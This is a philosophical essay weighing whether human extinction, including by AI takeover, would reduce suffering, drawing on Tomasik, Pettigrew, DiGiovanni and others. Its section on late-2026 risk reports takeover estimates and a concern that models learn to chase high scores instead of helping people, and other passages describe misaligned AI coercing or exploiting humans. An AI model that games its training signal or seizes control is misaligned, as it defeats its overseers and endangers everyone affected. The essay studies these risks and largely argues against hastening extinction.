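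Human control might therefore mean less suffering per mind but more minds. If people created ten times as many sentient minds as a misaligned AI would, total suffering would be lower under human control only if each mind suffered, on average, less than a tenth as much. A careful and compassionate civilisation might easily achieve that, but one that treated digital minds as ours treats farmed animals would not.

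The writers who disagree also make different assumptions about people. Gloor's argument for alignment starts with an AI that has compassionate goals, and the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* assumes that humane values would have at least some influence. Tomasik's column for human control includes sadists, indifferent game designers and people who want to spread wild nature through space. Leighton and Veldran's warning about flawed values is closer to Tomasik's view. They therefore disagree largely about how people would behave with almost unlimited power, and AI experts have no special knowledge of that.

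Tomasik's figures offer little support for hastening extinction, even if we take them at face value. A suffering-focused person might hope that extinction would prevent all 228 units of suffering under human control, but replacing humans with misaligned AI would prevent only 18, because the AI would produce 210 units itself.

Near misses could easily remove the remaining advantage. His estimate of 210 is for a typical misaligned AI. If one in a hundred were a near miss that caused ten times as much suffering, the average would rise to about 229, slightly more than under human control. Anyone who sped up AI development also couldn't ensure that the AI had harmless goals.

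### If people survived, or the AI built nothing

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warn that an AI might take control and leave people alive. Leighton and Veldran suggest that a misaligned AI might exploit people as a resource, or hurt them to make them obey or to deter resistance. Tomasik adds that it might keep some living things for experiments.

Life under an AI would not have to be miserable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a future in which people are safe and materially comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose, because machines do every meaningful activity better. That would be sad, but hardly worse than extinction. An AI may also not exploit people for long, because a superintelligence could probably build better workers than humans. It would then need a special motive to keep billions of people alive in pain, such as a threat against someone who cared about them or a distorted goal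 that involved humans.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends that people who warn about AI talk more about this possibility, on the grounds that political and business leaders have shown little fear of extinction but might pay attention to the prospect of lasting pain. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that such an outcome is likely.

How much this possibility matters depends on how likely misery was to begin with. Pettigrew put the risk of a long miserable future at 1 in 10 million. If an AI takeover had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, then by the earlier formula it would raise the overall risk as long as the survivors' chance of such a future were above 1 in 100,000. That threshold is very low, and it would be hard to show that a hostile superintelligence met it.

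Someone who thought humanity already had a 10 per cent chance of lasting misery would get the opposite result. Even if every survivor of a takeover suffered forever, the overall risk would be only 1 per cent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's remark about disempowerment is therefore not enough to answer a severe pessimist who expects a takeover to kill everyone. This calculation counts only human misery, so the answer would have to come from the suffering of the machines themselves.

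The AI might also destroy humanity and build nothing that lasted, either because it reached a limited goal and stopped or because it broke down with nobody left to maintain it. Human extinction would then end human suffering, much as a war that killed everyone would, though other animals would remain. If one misaligned AI in five never left Earth, the expected suffering in Tomasik's estimates would fall from 210 to 168. But he thinks such AIs would be rare, because an AI intelligent enough to defeat all of humanity would usually be able to expand and have a reason to.

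### What people know about the risk in late 2026

In a report of August 2026, the AI company Anthropic concluded that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that conclusion on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The main reason to think the risk is low will therefore weaken as models become more capable, and speeding up AI development would make that happen sooner.

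Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much starker warning in Toronto on 9 November, saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition.

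He later put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slowed progress. He also thought no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control it.

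These estimates are one expert's judgments, and forecasters have disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. They are also estimates of takeover, which people might survive, not of extinction or suffering.

How much suffering would follow depends partly on the AI's goals. Christiano invented a widely used method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Such training aims at human values, so a failure could be closer to a near miss than to a paperclip maximiser. But in *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) describes a worry raised at the Toronto lectures that models learn to get high scores instead of helping people. An AI that cared only about its score might have goals almost as alien as a paperclip maximiser's.

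Estimates of s-risks from AI are vaguer still. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, judged s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published their paper, considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, because the Center's estimate covers only the worst s-risks. More recent work has focused on identifying possible causes. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, for example, lists misuse, conflict and the concentration of power, but also notes that AI could help reduce suffering substantially.

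### Would extinction by AI be bad?

Torres applies the three views of extinction described earlier to the case of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Torres doubts this will happen, but thinks philosophers should be able to explain what would be wrong with it.

On an equivalence view, a violent takeover could be worse than the pain and early deaths alone would make it, because people who knew that everyone was about to die might also feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause. They could no longer take comfort in the world going on without them. If the AI instead used honest and convincing arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the resulting extinction. If the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, the verdict would depend on whether death can harm a person who never experiences it.

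Further-loss theorists would regret even an extinction brought about by persuasion, but some might not call it extinction if the AI took our place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which seems to include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants with a moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological. By these definitions, an AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction, but the deaths of more than eight billion people would be no less of a catastrophe.

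Most pro-extinctionists would condemn a violent AI takeover but prefer the world that followed. But a pro-extinctionist who cares about every sentient being would need to know what the AI built afterwards before judging whether the world had improved.

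## What would become of suffering if humans did disappear?

If humans died out and left no working AI behind, human suffering would end, but other animals would go on living and dying much as they do now. Later, another species might build a technological civilisation, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. Anyone who favours extinction to reduce suffering has to compare these possibilities with what humans would do if they survived.

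### The insects that people displace

Farms, roads and cities cover land where wild animals would otherwise live. Tomasik argues that humans therefore prevent a great deal of suffering, mostly among insects. In *Humanity's net impact on wild-animal suffering* (Reducing Suffering), he estimates that the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years each year. An insect-year is a year of insect life, lived by one insect or by several in succession.

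Tomasik starts with a rough figure of 10¹⁸ insects alive at any time. One index of invertebrate populations fell by 45 per cent in 40 years, and traps in a German nature reserve caught 78 per cent less insect mass in 2013 than in 1989. He doubts that the worldwide decline is that large, so he assumes that humans have reduced insect numbers by only 10 per cent. That makes 10¹⁷ fewer insects, or about 14 million for each of seven billion people.

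His doubts are reasonable. Such indexes average the declines of different species, so a few rare species can distort the result. In an example he quotes, 5,000 lions fall to 4,500, 500 tigers to 100, and 50 bears to five. The average decline is 60 per cent, but the total number of animals falls by only 17 per cent. The German traps also catch mainly flying insects, so they could miss changes in the soil. As a check, Tomasik estimates that forest loss alone would have reduced insect numbers by about 6 per cent, and he cites a study in which human changes to the land cut plant growth by about 5 per cent.

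People also breed animals for food, and that suffering could cancel out what they prevent. The answer depends on how much each animal counts:

| How animals count | Farm suffering, in equivalent wild animals | Wild animals prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals only | 48 billion | 50 billion |
| All animals, by number of neurons | 3 × 10¹⁵ insects | 10¹⁷ insects |
| All animals, by body mass | 7 × 10¹⁶ insects, for cattle alone | 10¹⁷ insects |

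Without insects, the two effects are nearly equal. If animals are weighted by body mass, pigs, sheep and chickens could make humanity's net effect harmful. Tomasik's conclusion therefore depends on counting insects for more than their size would suggest.

The answer also depends on whether insects can suffer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they can, and that a year of an insect's suffering would matter a hundred-thousandth as much as a year of a person's. The 14 million insect-years would then count for as much as 14 years of human suffering. If an insect's suffering mattered only a billionth as much, they would count for about half a day.

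Unless someone cares only about suffering, they also need to ask whether insects enjoy their lives, because fewer insects would also mean less happiness. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, argues that nobody has shown that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. The discussion of *Most animals have bad lives* includes an evolutionary argument against that claim. An insect that dies within days can't learn much from pain, so evolution may have made its pain mild, while the few insects that reach adulthood may get strong rewards for success. This argument is speculative too. *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives* objects that some people already act on the pessimistic view as if it were an established theory.

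### Nature without people

By Tomasik's figures, human extinction would eventually raise the number of insects by about a tenth. The other 10¹⁸ would exist whether or not humans survived, so extinction would leave nearly all of nature's suffering in place and add somewhat to it.

How soon the extra insects appeared would depend on the state of their habitats. In *Long run human impact on wild animal suffering*, Bentham's Bulldog points out that ecosystems recover slowly from mass extinctions. After the one that killed the dinosaurs, communities of ocean plankton were unstable for 1.8 million years, and the number of species took 10 million years to recover. But small animals that breed fast and die young tend to survive such events, and a commenter objects that fewer species need not mean fewer animals. Damage to the planet would also make little difference to the long-run total, because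 even 10 million years is only 1 per cent of a billion years.

Besides displacing wild animals, surviving humans might make their deaths less painful. A writer quoted by Reducing Suffering imagines an advanced civilisation sending small, invisible drones to ease the death of almost every animal on Earth. This would take only a tiny share of such a civilisation's resources, but people would have to want it. Anthony DiGiovanni thinks they may not, since many people, including many ethical vegans, object to interfering with nature.

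### What antinatalists leave out

In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Vinding (2021) argues that antinatalists tend to overlook the suffering that people prevent. Vinding's main example is Benatar's book, which includes the suffering of animals whose habitats people destroy but omits the births and suffering that this destruction prevents. Tomasik calculates that one birth in the United States may prevent 11 billion insects from living and dying, assuming a 79-year life and ten insect deaths per insect-year.

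Vinding argues that it would be a suspicious coincidence if persuading humans not to have children were also the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings. Vinding suggests that antinatalists might do more good by applying their arguments to wild animals, but doesn't conclude that people should have more children.

This is a serious problem for antinatalists who aim to minimise suffering. It is less of a problem for Benatar's main argument, that coming into existence harms the person who is born. He could accept Tomasik's numbers and still think it wrong to harm a child for the sake of insects. But if he counts the harm people do to animals as another reason against having children, he also has to count the harm people prevent.

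Tomasik doesn't think his estimate settles whether humanity is good for animals. People reduce wildlife on Earth, but their descendants could spread it to places that have none by making other planets habitable, sending microbes to them, or running detailed simulations of nature. He thinks suffering on billions of planets for trillions of years would be astronomically worse than suffering on one planet for the next 800 million years.

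DiGiovanni uses deliberately low figures to show that even a tiny chance of spreading wildlife into space could outweigh the suffering people prevent on Earth. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets, or simulate the same amount of it. The expected addition is then one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering, about ten times what Tomasik thinks people prevent now. For someone who wants fewer wild animals, human survival would probably be good if people stayed on Earth, but could easily be bad if they colonised space.

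### Could another species take our place?

A few thousand human survivors might rebuild civilisation within tens of thousands of years. If no humans survived, another species would have to evolve the intelligence to do it, which would presumably take millions of years. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik guesses there is about a 10 per cent chance that another species would eventually colonise space.

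He sees some reasons to think human-like intelligence could evolve again. Insects appeared about 400 million years ago, so even if only insects survived, evolution would have more than twice that long to produce it. Whales and dolphins also developed large brains independently of primates. About 35 million years ago, their brain size relative to their bodies increased roughly fourfold, and some species later came fairly close to humans on this measure. On the other hand, it is hard to imagine how an animal could develop written records underwater, and dinosaurs lasted for at least 135 million years without any sign of a civilisation.

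Evolution may also have more time than Tomasik assumed. As the Sun brightens, chemical reactions with rock remove carbon dioxide from the air, and scientists long expected this to starve most land plants in about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) found that the decline in carbon dioxide might slow and temporarily reverse. Land plants could then survive for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat killed them. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), which used a three-dimensional climate model, also puts the limit at about 1.8 billion years.

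### Was intelligence very unlikely?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to doubt that intelligence would evolve again. He noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, because the two timescales seemed unrelated. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce intelligent life, and the few that did would tend to produce it late.

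On this view, the delay comes from one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. If a planet needs *n* hard steps and completes them within its habitable period, it finishes the last one, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through. The Earth is 4.6 billion years old. If it stays habitable for another five billion years, as Carter assumed, the timing of our arrival fits about one hard step. One billion years left would fit four or five steps, and 1.9 billion would fit two or three. The newer estimates of how long plants can survive therefore suggest fewer hard steps than the one-billion-year figure does.

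Others doubt that there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that humans appeared late because Earth wasn't habitable for them earlier. The air has held enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. The changes that made the planet habitable for us may have been slow but not unlikely.

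Mills and colleagues also question whether a step must be improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Or the first species to take it may have prevented others from following, which biologists call "pulling up the ladder". Humans may have done this to Neanderthals and other relatives. Most abilities that seem necessary for technology exist to some degree in other species. Crows use tools, for example, and wolves can follow another animal's gaze. If humans are holding back competitors, our extinction would give them a chance to develop technology.

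The paper offers an alternative to Carter's model, not a disproof of it. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) sets out both views and lists Carter's candidates for hard steps: the origin of the genetic code and the last great advance in the brain. Only the second would matter after human extinction, since the remaining animals would already have a genetic code, complex cells and many-celled bodies.

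A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose one step remains and is equally likely to happen in any given million years. The chance that it happens before the plants die then depends on how long it takes on average:

| Average wait for human-like intelligence | Chance within 1 billion years | Chance within 1.8 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million years | 92% | 99% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 83% |
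| 10 billion years | 10% | 16% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% |

Tomasik's guess fits an average wait of about 10 billion years, which would count as a hard step. If Mills and colleagues are right, the wait could be much shorter. Still, there has been enough oxygen for about 400 million years, and the only civilisation we know of appeared at the end of that time. Mills and colleagues warn that traces of a much earlier one might be hard to recognise, but there is no positive evidence that one existed. The figures cover only intelligence, and an intelligent species might never develop space travel.

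It is also unclear whether our successors would be kinder. Tomasik thinks a species like bonobos might be more compassionate than we are, and one like chimpanzees or killer whales much less. He leans towards less, because humans value compassion unusually highly. But humans also invented factory farming, and DiGiovanni cites research suggesting that we are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates.

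### If someone else colonised space

Aliens could also colonise the space that humans would otherwise have settled. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that this should make people who are pessimistic about humanity less willing to accept its extinction. Our considered values are probably closer to those of our descendants than to those of another species, so colonisation by another species would probably be worse than colonisation by our descendants.

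DiGiovanni replies that being worse is not enough. Let the harm from human colonisation be 1. If humans die out, let *p* be the chance that others colonise space instead, and let their colonisation be *x* times as bad. Extinction then leads to an expected harm of *p* × *x*, so human survival is the lesser evil only if

*x* > 1/*p*.

Colonisation by others has to be more than ten times as bad as colonisation by humans if *p* is 0.1, and more than twice as bad if *p* is 0.5.

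This version is generous to the case for survival, because it assumes that the others would reach as much of space as humans could. They would probably start much later. Another species on Earth might need many millions of years to evolve, and aliens might need billions of years to get here. Since the universe is expanding, a civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. If the others could reach only half as much, they would have to cause twice as much harm in each region to make up for it:

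| Chance that others colonise (*p*) | How bad, if they reach as much as humans | How bad, if they reach half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 10 times | More than 20 times |
| 30%, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess | More than 3.3 times | More than 6.7 times |
| 50% | More than 2 times | More than 4 times |

Whether *x* could be that large depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering. Suppose human colonisation would create 90 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to create less happiness relative to suffering, and less of both in total. If the ratio and the total are both halved, the others create about 29.5 units of happiness and 65.5 of suffering. Subtracting suffering from happiness gives −10 for humans and −36 for the others, so *x* is 3.6 and survival is the lesser evil if *p* is above 28 per cent. A strict negative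 utilitarian counts only the suffering, 100 units against 65.5, and so prefers extinction whatever *p* is. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think that human colonisation would be only slightly bad.

### How likely are other civilisations?

Estimates of *p* vary enormously. If planets like Earth are extremely rare, *p* could be close to zero. Robin Hanson and others have proposed a model of "grabby aliens", which expand quickly and take over most of the space they can reach. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that this model depends on an assumption about evolution that Mills and colleagues have criticised. Their criticism doesn't imply that *p* is small, because if intelligence isn't improbable, there may be more civilisations than Hanson's model predicts. It would then be harder to explain why we haven't seen any.

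*Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* gives one of the highest estimates of the share of resources humans could have used that others would take if we never colonised space. The 84 per cent already allows for their late arrival, so by DiGiovanni's reasoning they would need to be only about 19 per cent worse than humans for our survival to be the lesser evil.

The introduction to the same series, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, adds the hypothesis that other civilisations would produce about as much value as ours. If both ideas are right, a pessimist would still consider human survival slightly worse than extinction, but extinction would prevent only 16 per cent of the harm. A person worried about a long, miserable future could then do much more good by improving what humans do in space than by removing them. The 84 per cent figure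 is far too speculative to rely on, but any substantial chance of other colonisers reduces what extinction could achieve.

The civilisations that spread furthest may be those that care most about spreading and least about how their members feel, which would raise *x*. But if humans survived and met such a civilisation, the two might go to war and cause suffering that would not have happened if only one had existed.

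### Could humans relieve suffering elsewhere?

The discussion so far leaves out any suffering that may exist in space before anyone colonises it, some of which humans might be able to relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that only humans or their superintelligent successors could end the cruelty of life in the wild on Earth, and that they might one day be responsible for a vast region of space. On this view, even a negative utilitarian could have reason to want humanity to survive.

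Brauner and Grosse-Holz used what they call "wild guesses" to try to work out whether humans would relieve more suffering than they caused. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about if we knew more. In that case, they expect our descendants to spend a quarter of their altruistic effort on relieving existing suffering. They also assume that our descendants will put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into deliberate harm, and that a unit of effort can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

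For every 100 units of altruistic effort, an expected five (20 per cent of 25) go towards relieving existing suffering. At 40 to 1, there are also 2.5 units of harmful effort, so humans relieve twice as much suffering as they create. DiGiovanni keeps the other assumptions but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result:

| Altruistic to harmful effort | Suffering relieved | Suffering created | Result |
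|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 5 | 2.5 | Humans relieve twice as much as they create |
| 20 to 1 | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 10 to 1 | 5 | 10 | Humans create twice as much as they relieve |

Neither ratio comes from data. DiGiovanni argues that values favouring the creation of more life will probably be the ones that spread through space. For example, people might sincerely try to help aliens by increasing their numbers, and so increase extreme suffering. Whether this counts as altruistic or harmful effort depends on one's view of suffering, which explains part of the disagreement about the ratio.

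Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe their result as an upper bound, because there may not be enough suffering within reach to use up a quarter of all altruistic effort. More importantly, they count only suffering that someone creates on purpose, whereas factory farming and most of the dangers Tomasik and Gloor describe are by-products of other aims. If the rest of our descendants' activities caused just 2.5 units of suffering for every 100 units of altruistic effort, there would be no net relief even at 40 to 1.

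## Is there a better way to make a miserable future less likely?

Someone who fears a long, miserable future can work on the things that would make it miserable, rather than accept the risk or end humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise this as their first objection to Pettigrew, before arguing that hastening extinction could backfire.

### The same cut in misery, with different results

Suppose two measures reduce the chance of a miserable future by the same amount, but one makes extinction more likely and the other makes happy or middling futures more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim that the second is better, whatever one's attitude to risk.

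The invented gamble from the discussion of risk aversion shows why. With misery worth −100, middling futures and extinction 0, and happiness +100, someone with the risk function *p*² valued survival at −11 and so preferred certain extinction. Now take five percentage points away from misery:

| Where the five points go | Misery | Middling | Extinction | Happiness | Value with *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
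| No change | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% | −11 |
| To extinction | 15% | 30% | 5% | 50% | −2.75 |
| To happiness | 15% | 30% | 0% | 55% | +2.5 |

Both changes raise the chance of avoiding misery from 80 to 85 per cent, which adds 8.25 to the value. The second change also raises the chance of happiness from 50 to 55 per cent, which adds another 5.25. A more cautious person would give this extra chance less weight, but always some, because the risk function always rises with probability. At an exponent of 2.6, roughly the most caution that Buchak thinks reasonable, the extra chance of happiness still adds 4.6.

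Moving the five points to the middling future gives −2.75, the same as moving them to extinction, but only because this example assigns both a value of 0. If the middling future were worth 10, moving the points there would give about 2.0, and moving them to extinction would give about 1.2.

The direct measure also makes this person prefer survival, now valued at +2.5, to certain extinction. A fairly small improvement in humanity's prospects can therefore remove a cautious person's reason to want humanity to end.

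The comparison favours extinction, because it takes the five points from misery alone. Pettigrew's quiet end would make every future in which humanity survives less likely. To cut the chance of misery by five points, it would need a one-in-four chance of success, which would also cut the chance of happiness to 37.5 per cent. The gamble would then be worth about −13.7, which is worse than leaving things as they were. This person would choose certain extinction over survival, but would reject a quiet attempt unless its chance of success was above about 62 per cent. Pettigrew's own figures give a different result because they make a long happy future so unlikely that a cautious person already gives it little weight.

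None of this shows that direct work can reduce the chance of misery by as much. If it could cut that chance by only one percentage point, while some other measure could shift 20 points from misery to extinction, the cautious person would prefer the other measure. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that no such measure seems available.

### Why a strict negative utilitarian can disagree

A strict negative utilitarian doesn't count the extra happiness. Even a very happy future would probably contain some suffering, while extinction would end all human suffering, so this person can rank extinction first even if both options reduce the chance of a miserable future equally.

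The difference may be tiny, though. Suppose the miserable future contains 100 units of suffering and the happy one contains 1. Moving five percentage points of probability from misery to extinction then prevents 5 units in expectation, while moving them to happiness prevents 4.95. If direct work were even 2 per cent more effective at reducing the chance of misery, a strict negative utilitarian should prefer it.

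The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* relies on the same comparison. It argues that the gap between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the gap between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. It adds that if science abolished suffering, a populated world would be just as good as an empty one by hedonistic negative utilitarian standards, and far better by everyone else's.

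The gap is small only if a decent future would contain little suffering. Tomasik's estimates for human control of space included a great deal of suffering that most people would overlook. If the happy future contained 50 units instead of one, moving the five points to it would prevent only 2.5 units, and direct work would have to be twice as effective to match extinction. A strict negative utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to care about the suffering in futures that other people call good.

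### What could people do directly?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. They expect this to be more feasible than hastening extinction, and more reliably good because it would also help people who are alive now. But nobody has measured how much any of this work changes the chance of a long, miserable future. The case for each kind of work depends on reasoning about causes, with some evidence about its more immediate effects.

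Dictators die, and their successors may change course. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) explains how AGI could remove this limit on how long a regime's goals last. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check their goals against the original version, so a government could use them to enforce the same constitution indefinitely. A dictator who was secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in power when AGI arrived.

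Forethought suggests spreading power over AGI so that no single country or company dominates, and using international agreements to slow its development and give people more time to deliberate. Both are meant to make a bad "lock-in" less likely, meaning a bad state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Knutsson discusses proposals to keep people with strongly sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative traits out of power. Some are political, while others involve genetic selection against such traits, which could give a government frightening powers if it became compulsory.

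Knutsson thinks conflict is perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering, especially a war that escalates between powers with advanced technology. He suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that relieve their suffering and strengthen their defences, which might make future wars less rewarding for aggressors. Barceló's review found that war makes people more hostile to former enemies, which supports part of this reasoning. The review doesn't show that this kind of help prevents wars, and better defences could also prolong a war or draw other countries in. The victims would still benefit even if the help had no long-term effect.

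Work against factory farming reduces animal suffering now and might make people more willing to care about unfamiliar minds later. Knutsson considers concern for all sentient beings important because vast suffering could otherwise arise among a group that everyone neglects. But factory farming grew enormously during a century in which moral concern widened, and better attitudes may do little if new technology creates victims faster than people learn to care about them. Wider concern could also make the threats that Gloor describes more effective.

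The first laws on digital minds may matter most. Forethought expects early decisions about their treatment and legal rights to be among those that could last, and recommends that treaties on digital minds include clauses requiring governments to reauthorise them. That would help with Gloor's worry about fixing a definition of suffering too early. But a treaty that protected digital minds well would also lapse if later governments lost interest.

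People could also limit how large a miserable future could become. Knutsson points out that if nobody could create vast numbers of new beings, severe misery would stay relatively limited, however badly things went. Forethought proposes a temporary ban on settling or claiming territory beyond Earth. If someone favours extinction mainly because they fear what humans would do in space, a ban like this addresses that fear without anyone having to die. It would be hard to enforce, and the first country to break it might gain a lasting advantage.

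### Would the threats come back?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh anticipate the objection that threats like totalitarianism are hard to eliminate and could return over a very long future. If so, working directly against them might only postpone the misery, while extinction would prevent it permanently.

How serious this is depends on whether the danger ever declines. Suppose that in every century there is a 0.1 per cent chance of falling into permanent misery, and that direct work halves it. The table also shows what happens if the danger itself halves from each century to the next:

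| Chance of permanent misery per century | Within 1,000 years | Within 100,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Always 0.05% | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% at first, then halving each century | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.05% at first, then halving each century | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The objection is correct if humanity will always face the same danger, because halving a constant danger barely reduces the total risk over a million years, let alone over Pettigrew's billion. But if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and the danger will fade, the objection is mistaken, because halving the danger at the start halves the total risk for all time.

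Forethought argues that the technology that could make a dictatorship permanent could also preserve institutions that prevent one, so the danger might fade. Groups that settled different star systems might also keep their territory indefinitely, because the distances would make defence much easier than attack. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. If it is right, people alive now could have a lasting influence on how much misery the future contains.

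This is speculative, and it makes mistakes more harmful. A constitution that people thought humane could overlook some kind of suffering and then be impossible to change. Forethought therefore also wants people to have time for moral reflection before anything becomes permanent.

### Killing people who want to live

Even if direct work achieved little, most people who would welcome extinction have other reasons not to pursue it. One is that it would mean killing people, unless it were done by persuading people not to have children.

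Knutsson thinks that involuntary extinction should count as mass death, and that there is no need to treat extinction itself as an additional wrong. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die. Knutsson also examines when people may put others at risk without their consent. It seems acceptable to drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, although this slightly endangers pedestrians, but it would be wrong to do so just to increase somebody's pleasure.

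This distinction counts against risting terrible suffering in order to fill space with happy people. It counts less clearly against hastening extinction, because someone who did that would be trying to prevent suffering, like the driver with the injured passenger. But the driver adds a small risk for pedestrians, while a person who hastened extinction would be trying to kill everyone. The victims wouldn't have agreed to it, and nearly all the people it was meant to spare would be others not yet born.

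Suffering-focused writers disagree about why death is bad. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that it is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not because a mind stops existing. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* considers suffering and frustrated preferences separately. If frustrated preferences are what matters, it says, extinction is a great evil, because nearly everyone strongly wants to live and wants humanity to continue. The FAQ admits that the frustrated preferences of a huge future population could outweigh this in theory. If only unpleasant experience matters, it accepts that a painless end to the universe would be good in theory, but it still opposes trying to bring one about, for practical reasons.

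### Why enemies are expensive

The first practical reason is that almost everyone else would consider trying to destroy the world close to the worst thing a negative utilitarian could do. It would provoke intense hostility and ruin the chance of the compromises Tomasik hopes for.

Vinding (2020) points out in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that almost everyone can agree the worst s-risks are worth avoiding, and that most people would support preventing intense suffering if it required very little of them. A movement they regard as hostile would waste this agreement, because few people will join it. Hatred and revenge are also among the likely causes of the worst s-risks, so a group that makes enemies increases the danger that someone will deliberately attack what it cares about.

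Other people have to decide now whether to trust those who think extinction would be better than survival, so being willing to attempt it matters even though success would leave no one to retaliate. Nobody would want to share power or dangerous technology with a group that was only cooperating until it could end the world. To make lasting agreements, its members need to rule out such an attempt even if they thought it would work.

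Vinding accepts that cooperation has limits, for example when the other side is aggressive, and doesn't think people should stop defending victims of extreme suffering for the sake of harmony.

### An act nobody can undo

Extinction is irreversible, and the person who wants it might be wrong about what matters. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* suggests that research on the brain could one day change how people understand pleasure and suffering, and so change what they value. Ending humanity now would remove any chance to act on what people might learn later.

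It adds that people who value happiness have more at stake. If they are right, extinction could lose a whole universe of happiness, so even a small chance that they are right should count heavily. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism, which favours extinction by 1 unit, and 10 per cent confident in a view that opposes it by 100. The expected value of extinction is then 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so you should oppose it. You would have to be more than 99 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism to favour extinction.

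That calculation treats a unit of value in one theory as equal to a unit in the other. Forethought describes several ways of putting theories on a common scale, but finds no agreement about which is right, or even about whether such comparisons make sense. If both theories instead had 1 unit at stake, the result would be 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and the same person would favour extinction. A strict negative utilitarian can also reply that a larger future could contain more suffering as well as more happiness, so more would be at stake under both theories.

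The simpler point about waiting is stronger, but waiting has a risk too. Once settlers had spread through space, nobody could call them back, even if everyone on Earth came to think that colonisation had been a mistake. That is a good reason to be cautious about colonisation, but it hardly supports an irreversible act today, when no settlers have left.

### When the most mistaken person acts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the act will happen even if only one of them overestimates its benefits. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few "could do little harm" and released them, and the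 rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the act is harmful by one standard deviation, so its true value is −1. One person would get it wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that someone acts is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Much worse acts are less likely to be done by mistake, but only while few people can carry them out. If the true value is −3, one person would get it wrong about once in 740 times, but among 1,000 people the chance that someone acts is 74 per cent.

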